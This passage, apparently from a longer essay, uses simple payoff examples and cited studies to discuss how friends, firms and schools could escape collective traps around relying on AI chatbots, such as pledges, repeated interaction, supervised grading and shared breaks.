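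The same design could help friends who have stopped calling one another. In the example where a chatbot is worth 5 points and calling is worth 10 times the share of friends who still call, someone who resumes calling alone gets nothing. Suppose the friends can sign a pledge to resume calling that takes effect once 60 of the 100 have signed. Calling is then worth 6 points, so nobody has to police the pledge, because each person who keeps it does better than by going back to the chatbot.

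A pledge alone can't solve a collective trap. If each member gains 2 points by using AI whatever the others do, each has a reason to sign the pledge and then break it. The firms in the layoff trap have the same incentive, so they would need a tax or an enforceable rule that cost each firm more than the firm would gain by automating further.

Small groups can also keep an agreement because their members deal with one another every week. Someone who breaks it gains 2 points the first week. If the others notice and give up too, he loses 3 points every week after that, so by the second week he is worse off than if he had kept his word. This works for ten friends who would notice his absence from the Friday dinner, but it works poorly for 100 firms or for anything people do in private. For example, parents can see a classmate's phone much more easily than they can tell who wrote her homework.

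Parents' comments about AI for schoolwork fit both patterns, so some parents might keep a pledge while others would be tempted to break it. By basing grades on supervised work, a school can reduce the temptation without watching anyone at home. AI-written homework then doesn't raise a child's grade, and families that use AI for explanations have no reason to stop.

Phone bans also show the limits of rules that apply only at school. Beland and Murphy (2016), in *Ill Communication*, found that exam results rose by about 0.06 standard deviations after English schools banned phones, with the largest gains among the lowest-achieving students. Goodyear and colleagues (2025) compared 30 English secondary schools and found that students at those with strict rules used their phones less during school hours, but not less overall, and had no better mental well-being. A ban on AI in class might similarly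 protect classwork but do little about how students use AI after school. However, phones distract students in ways that an AI tutor may not, so these findings may not apply to AI.

A shared break with a fixed end is less demanding than a permanent promise. Two weeks after the deactivation experiment ended, the volunteers who had gone without AI for 14 days reported using it less. Zhao and colleagues found that they also felt more competent and more in control of their lives than the comparison group, by 0.18 standard deviations each. The volunteers had taken the break individually and were paid for it. Friends who took a break together would have a further advantage, because the people they called would also be looking for someone to talk to.

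Some social norms can change without a pledge. Many people who confide in AI do so partly to avoid burdening anyone. Late at night, they have to guess which friends would want a call and which would rather sleep. If friends told each other beforehand when they were happy to take calls, they wouldn't have to guess, and anyone who still preferred the chatbot could use it.
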